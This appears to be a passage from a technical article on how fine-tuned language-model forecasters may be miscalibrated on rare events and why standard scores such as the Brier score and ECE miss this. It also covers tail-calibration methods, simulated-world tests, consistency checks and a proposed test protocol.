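Trainers can produce any number of unlikely questions by changing a threshold. One of Lightning Rod's examples is whether American consumer prices will have risen by at least 4.0 percent over a year, and a trainer could add versions for 5 and 6 percent. This would give the model practice with low probabilities, but a single inflation figure would resolve all three questions. Thresholds on unrelated quantities, such as rainfall in one country and bond yields in another, would add more independent evidence.

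### Forecasting when, instead of whether

Mantic tries to get more from each question by changing the form of the answer. The model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each one a weight and specifies a distribution over dates for it. The probability that the event happens by the deadline t is the weighted total:

P(by t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

Here w₁ is the weight on the first scenario and F₁(t) is the chance of the event by the deadline in that scenario. For a resignation within three months, the model might put 95 percent on business as usual, where the chance of resignation is 0.2 percent, and 5 percent on a serious scandal, where it is 16 percent. The total is about 1 percent, most of it from the scandal. Working through how an event could happen may keep a model from giving it too low a probability, but if the model leaves out the scandal, its forecast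 will be 0.2 percent.

Small probabilities are also easier to judge when expressed as how often an event would happen. If an event happens at random at a constant average rate, a 1 percent chance over three months means about once in 25 years, and a 0.1 percent chance means about once in 250 years. A model that has read a country's history can compare those figures with the record, but it can't distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent using a single resolved question.

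But the result can depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the model predicts an event in 12 months, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. The chance that the event happens within three months is then 0.13 percent. With a standard deviation of four months, the chance is 1.2 percent, about nine times as high, and the model can only guess which standard deviation is right.

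Many events never happen, and a distribution over dates needs to allow for that. *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026) multiplies the chance that the event ever happens by the chance that, if it does, it happens before the deadline. If those are 20 and 5 percent, the forecast is 1 percent instead of 5 percent, and it can't exceed 20 percent however distant the deadline. Mantic's model could get nearly the same effect by placing one scenario in the far future.

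The evidence that this structure helps is indirect. Without Mantic's research and its tools for building the distribution, training improved the score by three points instead of seven. That comparison removed both at once, so the research may account for the whole difference. The post gives no separate results for low forecasts.

The reward limits what a model can learn from the structure, because Mantic scores only the final probability, using the Brier score. Forecasting 0.1 percent for a 1 percent event still worsens the expected score by only 0.000081 compared with forecasting 1 percent. An event that happens the day after the deadline counts the same as one that never happens. Scoring the whole distribution over dates would let the model learn from such near misses, which are more common than yes resolutions for rare events.

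## Why the usual test scores miss errors on rare events

Researchers normally test a model on new questions to find its errors, but questions on which a rare event happened are as scarce in test sets as in training sets. The two most common scores, the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE), also average over every question, so a tenfold error on the least likely events hardly changes either score.

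### A tenfold error in a test of 1,265 questions

Turtel and colleagues' 2025 Polymarket test had 1,265 questions. Suppose 300 of them were about events with a true probability of 1 percent, and the model gave each a probability of 0.1 percent. On average, three of these events would happen, compared with 0.3 if the forecasts were correct.

Each of the 300 forecasts is 0.9 percentage points too low, and each has a Brier regret of 0.000081. Averaged over the whole test, the error adds:

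ECE: 300/1,265 × 0.009 = 0.0021

Brier score: 300/1,265 × 0.000081 = 0.00002

The next table compares these amounts with the published results for the seven combined ReMax forecasts.

| Score | Published result | 95% confidence interval | Added by the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.041 to 0.082 | 0.0021 |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.178 to 0.203 | 0.00002 |

The confidence interval for ECE extends about ten times as far in each direction as the error would move the score. For the Brier score, it extends about 650 times as far, and narrowing it to the size of the error would take more than 500 million questions of the same mix. A single unreadable answer can raise the average Brier score more than all 300 bad forecasts combined. Turtel and colleagues gave such answers a Brier score of 0.25, so one of them raises the average by 0.0002 if the model would otherwise have scored close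 to zero on that question.

Comparing two models on the same questions is much more sensitive, because most of the luck in the outcomes cancels out. If one model said 0.1 percent, the other said 1 percent, and they agreed on everything else, about 1,900 questions on events with a true probability of 1 percent would typically produce a significant difference in Brier score. But real models also disagree on ordinary questions, and those disagreements would hide the difference on rare events.

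The log score is more sensitive, but the error would still lower its average by only 0.0033. That is about half a point on the Metaculus scale that Thinking Machines used to report Mantic's results, whereas training gained seven points. Paleka and colleagues recommend publishing at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score. This is sensible advice in general, but all three would look normal despite this error.

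Skill on rare events also has little effect on average scores. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions on events with a 50 percent chance and 50 on events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but improves their score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is better, since lower is better. A developer who picks models by average Brier score would therefore choose the second.

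*Is Capability a Liability* (2026), a study of epidemic forecasts, found a case where the choice of score reversed the result. More capable models raised their 90th percentile, the level they gave an outcome only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. This helped when the outcome was extreme and hurt in the more common cases when it was not. They looked better on a Brier score for one conventional threshold, but worse when the scoring covered the upper tail of the same forecasts. They overestimated the chance of extreme outcomes, which is the opposite of overconfidence on rare events, but this error also did not show up in the Brier score.

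### How bins merge 0.1, 1 and 5 percent

ECE depends on differences between probabilities, not their ratios. A forecast of 5 percent for an event with a 5.9 percent chance adds as much to ECE as a forecast of 0.1 percent for an event with a 1 percent chance.

Sorting the forecasts into bins loses more information, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. This example shows a bin that runs from 0 to 10 percent:

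| Forecast | Questions | True probability | Events implied by the forecasts | Events expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 1% | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 90 | 2% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Whole bin | 390 | 1.2% on average | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The bin looks perfectly calibrated, although every forecast in it is wrong. If the developers corrected the 300 lowest forecasts to 1 percent, the forecasts in the bin would add up to 7.5 expected events instead of 4.8, and ECE on the 1,265 questions would get worse by 0.0021. A model could plausibly show this combination of errors if it started out giving unlikely events too much probability and training then lowered only some of those forecasts too far.

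Turtel and colleagues divided the Polymarket test questions into bins of 126 or 127. The 300 forecasts of 0.1 percent would fill two bins, and the rest would share a third with higher forecasts. The cancellation would not occur in the two full bins, but each would contain 1.3 events on average and have a 28 percent chance of containing none. In a bin with no events, the wrong forecast of 0.1 percent would be 0.1 percentage points from the observed frequency, while the correct forecast of 1 percent would be a full point away.

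Equal-count bins also separate the lowest forecasts only if the model makes enough of them. After the safeguards, 13.1 percent of forecasts fell in the lowest and highest tenths of the probability scale combined. That is only about 166 questions, so the lowest bin probably mixed forecasts of very different sizes.

By chance alone, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on this test, about 14 times what the tenfold error adds. Chance caused a similar problem in the comparison of scoring rules.

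### How many questions a test needs

An evaluator who examined the 300 forecasts of 0.1 percent separately, rather than relying on average scores, would have a good chance of detecting a tenfold error. If the forecasts were right, the chance of two or more of the events happening would be only 3.7 percent. If the true probability of each event were 1 percent, that chance would be 80 percent.

Smaller errors are harder to find. In the next table, we assume that the questions are independent and allow at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting correct forecasts.

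| Questions given 0.1% | Events needed to reject 0.1% | Chance of detection if the truth is 1% | Chance of detection if the truth is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 39% | 14% |
| 300 | 2 | 80% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 99% | 35% |
| 3,000 | 7 | almost 100% | 79% |

Showing that a low forecast is right takes more data than showing that it is badly wrong. Suppose none of the events happen. If each has a true probability q, the chance of this in n independent questions is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

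(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

q ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − q) ≈ −q for small q. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 questions without an event, an evaluator can reject a rate of 1 percent, but rejecting a rate of 0.1 percent takes 3,000 questions without an event. If one event happens, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and rejecting 1 percent takes about 470 questions.

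Even with 3,000 questions, a model whose forecasts of 0.1 percent were exactly right would rarely pass this test, which requires that none of the events happen. The chance of that is only 5 percent, so the model would normally pass only if the events were rarer than it forecast. If forecasts of 0.1 percent made up the same share of the test set as in the Polymarket example, collecting 3,000 of them would take about 12,650 questions in total.

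### When one crisis decides many answers

The rule of three applies to independent questions, but news questions often depend on the same shock. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten, each group tied to its own possible crisis. Each crisis has a 2 percent chance of happening, and if it does, each of the ten events in its group has a 50 percent chance. Every event still has a probability of 1 percent, but the chance that a group contains no events is 98 percent, compared with 90 percent for ten independent questions.

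Rejecting a rate of 1 percent then takes about 149 groups without an event, or 1,490 questions instead of 300. If the crises are ten times rarer, rejecting a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 15,000 questions instead of 3,000. The number of possible crises matters much more than the number of questions about each one.

Clustering also makes the tenfold error harder to detect. Among 300 questions in 30 such groups, the chance of seeing at least two events falls from 80 to about 45 percent. Two events are also weaker evidence against the model, because events in the same group tend to occur together. If the true probability were 0.1 percent, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 3.7 to about 5.8 percent.

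In the worst case, all 300 questions depend on one crisis, and the model that forecast 0.1 percent has a 98 percent chance of beating the model that forecast 1 percent. When many models compete on one such test, the winner is likely to owe its rank partly to a bold guess, as Paleka and colleagues warn. For rare crises, the bold guess is that nothing will happen, which usually scores well.

### What the published tests report below 5 percent

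The main tests of forecasters trained by preference or reinforcement learning differ in size and in how much calibration detail they include. The last column of the table shows the rule-of-three upper bound for an impossibly favorable case, in which the model gave every event a probability of 0.1 percent, no event happened and all the questions were independent.

| Test | Size | Published calibration measure | Lowest rate the test could reject |
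|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, preference training | 2,300 questions | None | 0.13% |
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | 1,265 questions | ECE, equal-count bins | 0.24% |
| Turtel and colleagues, five scoring rules | 965 questions | ECE and calibration curves | 0.31% |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 500 generated and 293 Metaculus questions | ECE | 0.6% and 1.0% |
| Chandak and colleagues | 302 open-ended and 449 Metaculus questions | Calibration curves for open-ended questions | 1.0% and 0.7% |
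| Ye and colleagues | 797 dated forecasts on 230 events | Reliability and top-choice calibration | 1.3%, counting each event once |
| Thinking Machines, Mantic's model | One Metaculus tournament | None | Not available |

None of the seven papers includes results or tables showing how often events happened when the model gave them less than a 5 percent chance, or how many questions had forecasts that low.

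The Polymarket paper comes closest to measuring errors on rare events. It reports the share of forecasts in the lowest and highest tenths of the probability range, and that many forecasts near zero rose after the safeguards. It does not report how often those events happened, so readers cannot tell whether the new forecasts were high enough.

The 4,825 forecasts in the scoring-rule study came from only 965 questions. Sampling a model several times per question adds no new outcomes, and using several dates per event, as in the test by Ye and colleagues, doesn't either.

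That test does have the advantage of including many wrong answers, about 1,600 of roughly 1,800 distinct answers, because its events had about eight possible answers on average. Many of the wrong answers presumably had low probabilities, but the ten bins that Ye and colleagues used are too wide to separate them, and the second measure covers only the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Sorting the same forecasts into narrower bins at the low end could yield the most informative result of the seven, though the answers to one question are not independent, since exactly one of them comes true.

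OpenForecaster answers open-ended questions with its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, so a low probability doesn't mean that a stated event is unlikely. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing answers given a probability below 10 percent with "I do not know." That may reduce false statements, but someone assessing the risk of a disaster needs to know whether it is 0.1 or 5 percent.

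*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* includes a calibration graph for the pretrained model, but that graph alone cannot show how fine-tuning changed the model's lowest forecasts.

### Why a lower ECE after training does not settle the question

Training can greatly improve ECE while making the lowest forecasts worse. For example, a test set might contain 750 questions with a true probability of 30 percent and 250 with a true probability of 1 percent. Before training, the model forecasts 40 percent for the first group and, correctly, 1 percent for the second. After training, it forecasts 30 percent and 0.1 percent. If each group has its own bin and outcomes occur at their expected rates, ECE falls from 0.075 to about 0.002, a reduction of 97 percent, even though the forecasts for rare events have gone from correct to ten times too low.

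The published improvements are large enough to hide errors on rare events. On the 293 Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, training lowered ECE by 0.113. If training had also introduced a tenfold error on about a quarter of the questions, that error would add only 0.002 to ECE. Chance differences between training runs have a far larger effect. In the scoring-rule study, the ECEs of the three log-trained models differed by up to 0.032.

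A model can also lower its ECE by giving up useful distinctions. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 becomes pope. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5 percent to each of the rest. If the 10 percent and 0.5 percent forecasts go into separate bins, the second forecaster's ECE is about 0.01, while the first's is zero. Yet the second forecast is clearly more useful, and it has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

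The missing results could also hide an improvement. Several of the original models gave too much probability to events in general, so training may have brought their forecasts for rare events closer to the true frequencies. One would expect ECE to fall in that case, but also if training had pushed those forecasts well below the true frequencies.

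## Ways to measure calibration on rare events

Average scores hide errors on rare events, but scoring models only on the disasters that happened favors a model that always predicts disaster.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

Suppose 1,000 questions each have a true probability of 1 percent, and ten resolve yes. One model forecasts 1 percent every time, and another forecasts 90 percent.

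| Forecast | Brier score on the ten yeses | Brier score on all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0099 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.802 |

The alarmist scores almost perfectly on the ten disasters, while the correct forecaster does very badly. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after the dilemma this creates for honest forecasters. In one of its simulations, an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the best possible forecast of a number. The extremist's average error over 10,000 outcomes is 2.51, against 0.64 for the best forecast. But on the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's error is smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35.

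Giving the disasters extra weight causes a milder form of the same problem. If each yes counts w times as much as each no, the forecast with the best expected Brier or log score is no longer the true probability q but:

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If a score weights yes outcomes 99 times as heavily as no outcomes (w = 99), the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 1 percent chance is 50 percent. Repeating yes examples in a training set to make up for their scarcity would teach the model to overestimate rare events in the same way.

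Sorting forecasts by outcome is also misleading, because even a calibrated forecast looks too low after an extreme event (*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, 2023).

An evaluator can safely select questions by anything fixed before the outcome, such as the forecast or the kind of event. For example, all questions to which the model gave less than 1 percent would be a fair sample, as would all questions about bank failures. When comparing two models, the evaluator should include every question that either model considered unlikely. Using only one model's low forecasts would include that model's worst underestimates and leave out the other's.

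### How often extremes happen, and how extreme they are

Weather forecasters have worked on this problem longer than AI researchers have. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part definition of calibration for forecasts of a number, such as tomorrow's rainfall, when that number is very high. Let Y be the outcome, t a high threshold and F(t) the forecast probability that Y is at most t.

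The occurrence condition is that the outcome exceeds the threshold as often as the forecasts imply. As t rises towards the most extreme possible values, this ratio should approach 1:

Probability that Y exceeds t / average of 1 − F(t)

The severity condition concerns how far the outcome goes above the threshold. Once the outcome has exceeded t, the forecast implies this probability that it did so by at most x:

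[F(t + x) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

If a forecast gives a 2 percent chance of more than 15 millimeters of rain and a 0.5 percent chance of more than 25, it implies a one in four chance that rain above 15 millimeters will also exceed 25. To check whether forecasts get the severity of extreme events right, the evaluator finds where each extreme outcome falls, on a scale from 0 to 1, within the distribution its forecast implied for outcomes above the threshold. If the forecaster is calibrated, these positions are spread evenly across the scale.

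Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every level of heavy rain still passes the severity check, because the doubling cancels in the fraction. A forecaster who predicts the right number of heavy storms but underestimates how heavy they are passes only the occurrence check.

Allen and colleagues applied both checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts with two statistical models that assumed differently shaped distributions. The model with the lighter tail had an average score only about 1 percent better, and its forecasts were badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The other model's forecasts were much more reliable there, but even the more reliable model had a p-value of 0.04 on the occurrence test at 15 millimeters. The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat all forecasts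 as independent and one storm can bring rain to many stations.

The paper also explains why a better average score cannot replace such checks. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues show that using several scores together does not help. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Even under the log score, the expected penalty for understating an event's probability tenfold shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer.

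### Counting events against the sum of the forecasts

Most questions for AI forecasters have only a yes or a no, so severity does not arise. The occurrence check carries over directly:

Occurrence ratio = number of events that happened / sum of the forecasts

A ratio above 1 means the model's forecasts were too low. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 independent events a 0.2 percent chance, and nine of them happen. The forecasts add up to two expected events, so the ratio is 4.5. If the forecasts were right, the chance of nine or more events would be about 0.0002. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.1 to 8.5, so the model clearly understates the risk, but the size of the error is uncertain.

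That small chance assumes the events are independent. If six of the nine came from one war, the evidence is much weaker. A cautious evaluator can group questions by shared cause and count each group at most once. The chance that a group contains any event is never more than the sum of its forecasts, however dependent the events are. In this example, four groups contain an event, compared with an expected two at most, which could happen by chance about 14 percent of the time. This method only requires the groups to be independent of each other.

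The ratio can also hide errors that cancel. The earlier bin, with 300 forecasts of 0.1 percent and 90 forecasts of 5 percent, has an expected ratio of exactly 1, but the ratios for the two groups are 10 and 0.4. Bins should therefore be spaced by multiples, such as 0.1 to 0.3 percent and 0.3 to 1 percent, rather than in equal steps.

A model that gives every country a 1 percent risk of a coup will also pass the check, even if the true risk is 0.1 percent in half of them and 1.9 percent in the other half. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the check within groups defined by information that forecasters could have used. Splitting the countries by recent unrest would give ratios near 0.1 and 1.9. Each extra split leaves fewer events per group and adds another chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator should choose the splits in advance.

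Questions about several thresholds for the same quantity also let us check how severe a model expects rare events to be. For example, if a model gives inflation a 2 percent chance of exceeding 6 percent and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 7 percent, its forecasts imply that inflation will exceed 7 percent in half the cases where it exceeds 6 percent.

### Scores that give more weight to extreme thresholds

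A score can emphasize extremes and remain proper if the weights depend on the threshold in the question instead of the outcome. The usual score for a forecast of a number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), adds up the Brier scores for "Will the outcome be at most z?" over every value of z. The threshold-weighted version multiplies each of those Brier scores by a weight w(z):

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − [1 if Y ≤ z, otherwise 0])² dz

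If w(z) is 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it, only the questions about extremes count toward the score. These weights apply to outcome levels, unlike the earlier weight functions, which apply to probabilities. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist had a better CRPS than the best forecaster when only extreme outcomes were judged (0.79 against 0.96, where lower is better). The threshold-weighted CRPS reversed the order, with 0.575 for the extremist and 0.018 for the best forecaster.

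For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is to decide in advance to weight a question about 7 percent inflation more heavily than one about 3 percent. This gives rare events more influence on the average, but it also multiplies the random variation from their outcomes by the same factor.

Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at telling a right forecast from a wrong one than tests based on the ordinary log score. They explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that when one of two forecasts is correct, the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how probable each forecast made the observed outcomes, and its logarithm is the difference between the two total log scores. The results below compare forecasts of 0.1 and 1 percent on 300 independent questions.

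| Events that happened | Better-supported forecast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 15 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 7 to 1 |
| 3 | 1% | 68 to 1 |

Once an evaluator has chosen a set of unlikely questions, an elaborate score therefore adds little. The log score already uses the evidence well, and adding questions would help far more than changing the score's weights.

### Adding a tail penalty to training

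A developer who can measure tail calibration can also train for it. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried this with forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They counted anything above 12.5 meters per second, roughly the windiest 2.5 percent of observations, as extreme. To the usual CRPS loss they added either a threshold-weighted score or a direct penalty for tail miscalibration:

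Loss = average CRPS + γ × added term

The penalty combines the occurrence and severity checks, and γ sets its strength. The table shows the change from ordinary CRPS training on later data, with γ = 5. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Forecasting model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Linear model | Weighted score | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
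| Neural network, fixed distribution shape | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network, fixed distribution shape | Weighted score | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| Generative neural network | Weighted score | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

The 187 percent deterioration in the linear model's overall calibration overstates the harm, because that calibration was very good to begin with. In absolute terms, the model's tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Still, the weighted score seems the better choice, because it cut tail error by nearly half in all three models and barely worsened CRPS. When the team penalized only severity and ignored how often extremes occurred, performance on every other measure fell sharply.

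Wessel and colleagues trained each neural network 100 times, changing only the random parts of training. Without any added term, the 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Both added terms reduced this variation. Two training runs of a language model with the same Brier score could likewise differ greatly on rare events, and choosing between them by Brier score would leave that difference to chance.

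None of the language-model teams above reports using a tail penalty, and a simple version could backfire. Suppose a trainer penalizes the absolute gap between the number of events and the sum of the forecasts in each batch of 32 questions. If each event has a 1 percent chance, 72 percent of batches contain none. The average absolute gap is smallest when the forecasts add up to the median number of events, which is zero, so the penalty would reward forecasts of zero. Squaring the gap solves this, because the average squared gap is smallest when the forecasts add up to the mean of 0.32 events, or 1 percent per question. The signal would still be noisy, so a trainer would need thousands of questions before the penalty helped much.

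### Tests with known probabilities

All these methods infer a probability from yes-or-no outcomes. In a few settings, the evaluator can instead know the probability, or estimate it closely, and compare it directly with the forecast.

Simulated worlds are the most flexible option. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecaster reads a report on the state and history of a simulated game world and answers questions about its future. The software then continues the simulation to resolve them. *CivWorldBench* (2026) also includes yes-or-no questions about simulated worlds. One continuation gives only one outcome, as with a news question, but an evaluator could restart the same world 10,000 times with new random numbers. An event with a 1 percent chance would happen about 100 times, so the evaluator could estimate its probability to within about 0.1 percentage points and show from a single question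 that a forecast of 0.1 percent was far too low.

But the restarted world contains facts that the forecaster never saw. Suppose a city looks calm in the report, but in one of every 20 worlds that fit the report, a hidden plot gives it a 20 percent chance of revolt. In the others the chance is zero. The right forecast is 1 percent, yet restarting any one world will give either 20 percent or zero. The evaluator must therefore average over many worlds. Restarting still helps, because the restart probabilities vary less than single outcomes. In this example, the evaluator needs only about a fifth as many worlds as it would using single outcomes to get the same precision.

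Lotteries provide exact probabilities. If a fair lottery draws six numbers from 49, the chance that two particular numbers both come up is 1.28 percent, and the chance that three particular numbers all do is 0.11 percent. A model that gives both the same forecast is failing to distinguish between small probabilities. But a model can get both right by arithmetic, so passing shows only that it will state a very low probability.

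Insurance and hazard records are closer to real forecasting, but their probabilities are estimates. If 20,000 similar homes had 200 fires in a year, the annual risk was about 1 percent, with a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points if the fires were independent. If a region had three severe floods in 300 years, the best estimate is also 1 percent a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. The risk may also have changed over three centuries. The flood record could show that a forecast of 0.01 percent was probably too low, but not that a forecast of 0.5 percent was.

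A model given details about one house should not just repeat the average for all houses. A fair test compares its average forecast over a random sample of houses with the recorded rate.

### A loss for very small known probabilities

Once the evaluator has a reference probability q, the remaining choice is how to score a forecast p against it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed a loss for this purpose. They wanted to estimate how often a random input makes a small language model produce a particular word or word fragment, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is:

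B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

This is the earlier regret integral with the weight function (t + ε)^(−α), which gives more weight to small probabilities as α increases. The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite for a forecast of zero. For a whole test set, each loss is multiplied by q^(α−2), so a tenfold error counts about the same for a 1 percent event as for an event a thousand times rarer.

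The next table gives that weighted loss for tenfold errors, ignoring ε.

| α | Comparable score | Forecast ten times too low | Forecast ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 0.41 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | None in common use | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The Brier score penalizes overstating a small risk tenfold 100 times as much as understating it tenfold. The log score also penalizes the overstatement more. An α of 1.5 penalizes the two errors equally, and higher values penalize understatement more. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

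The choice of α can change which method scores best. They compared estimation methods on three small language models, using reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. With α = 1.5, their own method scored better than the strongest competing method on two of the models and tied on the third. With α = 2, the competing method scored better because it tended to overestimate, which that setting penalizes less than underestimating. An evaluator should choose α before seeing any results, based on how harmful overestimates and underestimates would be.

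Part of this carries over to news events. The integral becomes a proper score for yes-or-no questions if we replace q with an outcome label of 0 or 1. The weight q^(α−2) is harder to replace, because nobody knows the true probability of a coup. Using the outcome to set the weight would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, and using the model's own forecast would let the model influence the weight. An outside estimate made beforehand, such as a market price, would be safe, because an error in it would change only how much each question counts.

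Even with billions of samples, the reference probabilities for the rarest events are uncertain. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the reference is based on about four occurrences and has a standard error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeat their main comparisons without the least certain references.

### Looking for contradictions

Some errors can be detected before any question resolves. A government that falls by June has also fallen by December, so the forecast for the later deadline should not be lower. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Another of their rules requires the forecast for an event to match the probability implied by forecasts for the separate cases. In the earlier resignation example, the chances with and without a scandal combined to about 1 percent.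 A direct forecast of 0.1 percent would be inconsistent with them, but this wouldn't show which number is wrong.

The usual measures of inconsistency give low scores to large relative contradictions between small probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate how much a bettor could win for certain by trading at the model's stated probabilities. If a model gives a 50 percent chance that an event happens by June and 40 percent that it happens by December, the bettor gains 5 cents per dollar staked. If it gives 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the gain is only 0.45 cents, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic measure that is more sensitive near zero. Their formula gives the two pairs scores of 0.0102 and 0.0047, but their cutoff for a violation is 0.01, so the tenfold contradiction does not count as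 one. For rare events, an evaluator should report the ratio of the two forecasts.

Consistency does tend to accompany accuracy. Across 15 models forecasting stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two. But making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news search and tried several ways of reconciling related questions:

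| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nested events |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +5% |
| Fine-tuned model that reads the original reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |

Negative numbers are improvements. One method removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The fine-tuned model did best on accuracy, apparently because it could weigh the evidence behind conflicting answers. Without the original reasoning, its gain fell to 2.7 percent.

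No consistency check can detect a model that understates every probability by the same factor. If the true chances are 1 percent by June and 2 percent by December, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.2 percent still satisfy the deadline rule. Training a model only to avoid contradictions would not correct that error.

### A test protocol

A team that wants to know whether fine-tuning made its model overconfident on rare events could proceed as follows.

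1. **Write the questions from complete lists.** Pick kinds of event that have happened in roughly 0.1 to 5 percent of past cases, such as a central bank governor leaving within the month, and ask about every country instead of those in the news. Cover many unrelated causes. Keep adding questions until each model gives at least 1,000 forecasts near 0.1 percent, which the team can count before anything resolves.

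2. **Record the forecasts.** Give the original model and at least three separately trained versions the same evidence. Take one forecast per question, as a user would, and do not round it. Where a model forecasts more than 50 percent, treat the opposite answer as the event.

3. **Fix the rules.** Use three bins for each model's forecasts: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, and 1 to 5 percent. Three tests call for a stricter limit of about 1.7 percent on false alarms in each. For 1,000 independent forecasts of 0.1 percent, five events are then enough to reject them. This would catch a tenfold error 97 percent of the time but a threefold error only 18 percent of the time.

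4. **Resolve every question after its deadline.** The people doing this should not see the forecasts. They should check each yes by hand and prefer events with an official register. Spot checks cannot validate the nos well enough, since by the 3/n rule, 300 correct nos still allow a missed-event rate of 1 percent.

5. **Calculate the occurrence ratio in each bin,** with its confidence interval. Then repeat the test counting each shared cause once.

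6. **Compare the original and trained models directly.** Use the log score on all questions to which either gave less than 5 percent, with both forecasts clipped at 0.01 percent.

7. **Add simulated worlds and consistency checks.** Restarted simulations can show tenfold errors with far fewer questions, and contradictions can show where to look for them. Neither should override the results on real events.

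Suppose the original model's ratio in the lowest bin is 0.4. Training has corrected excessive caution if the trained versions' ratios are near 1, and has made them overconfident if the ratios are near 5. If the forecasts in a bin add up to only one expected event and none occurs, there is too little data to tell, and the team should report the count and keep collecting questions.
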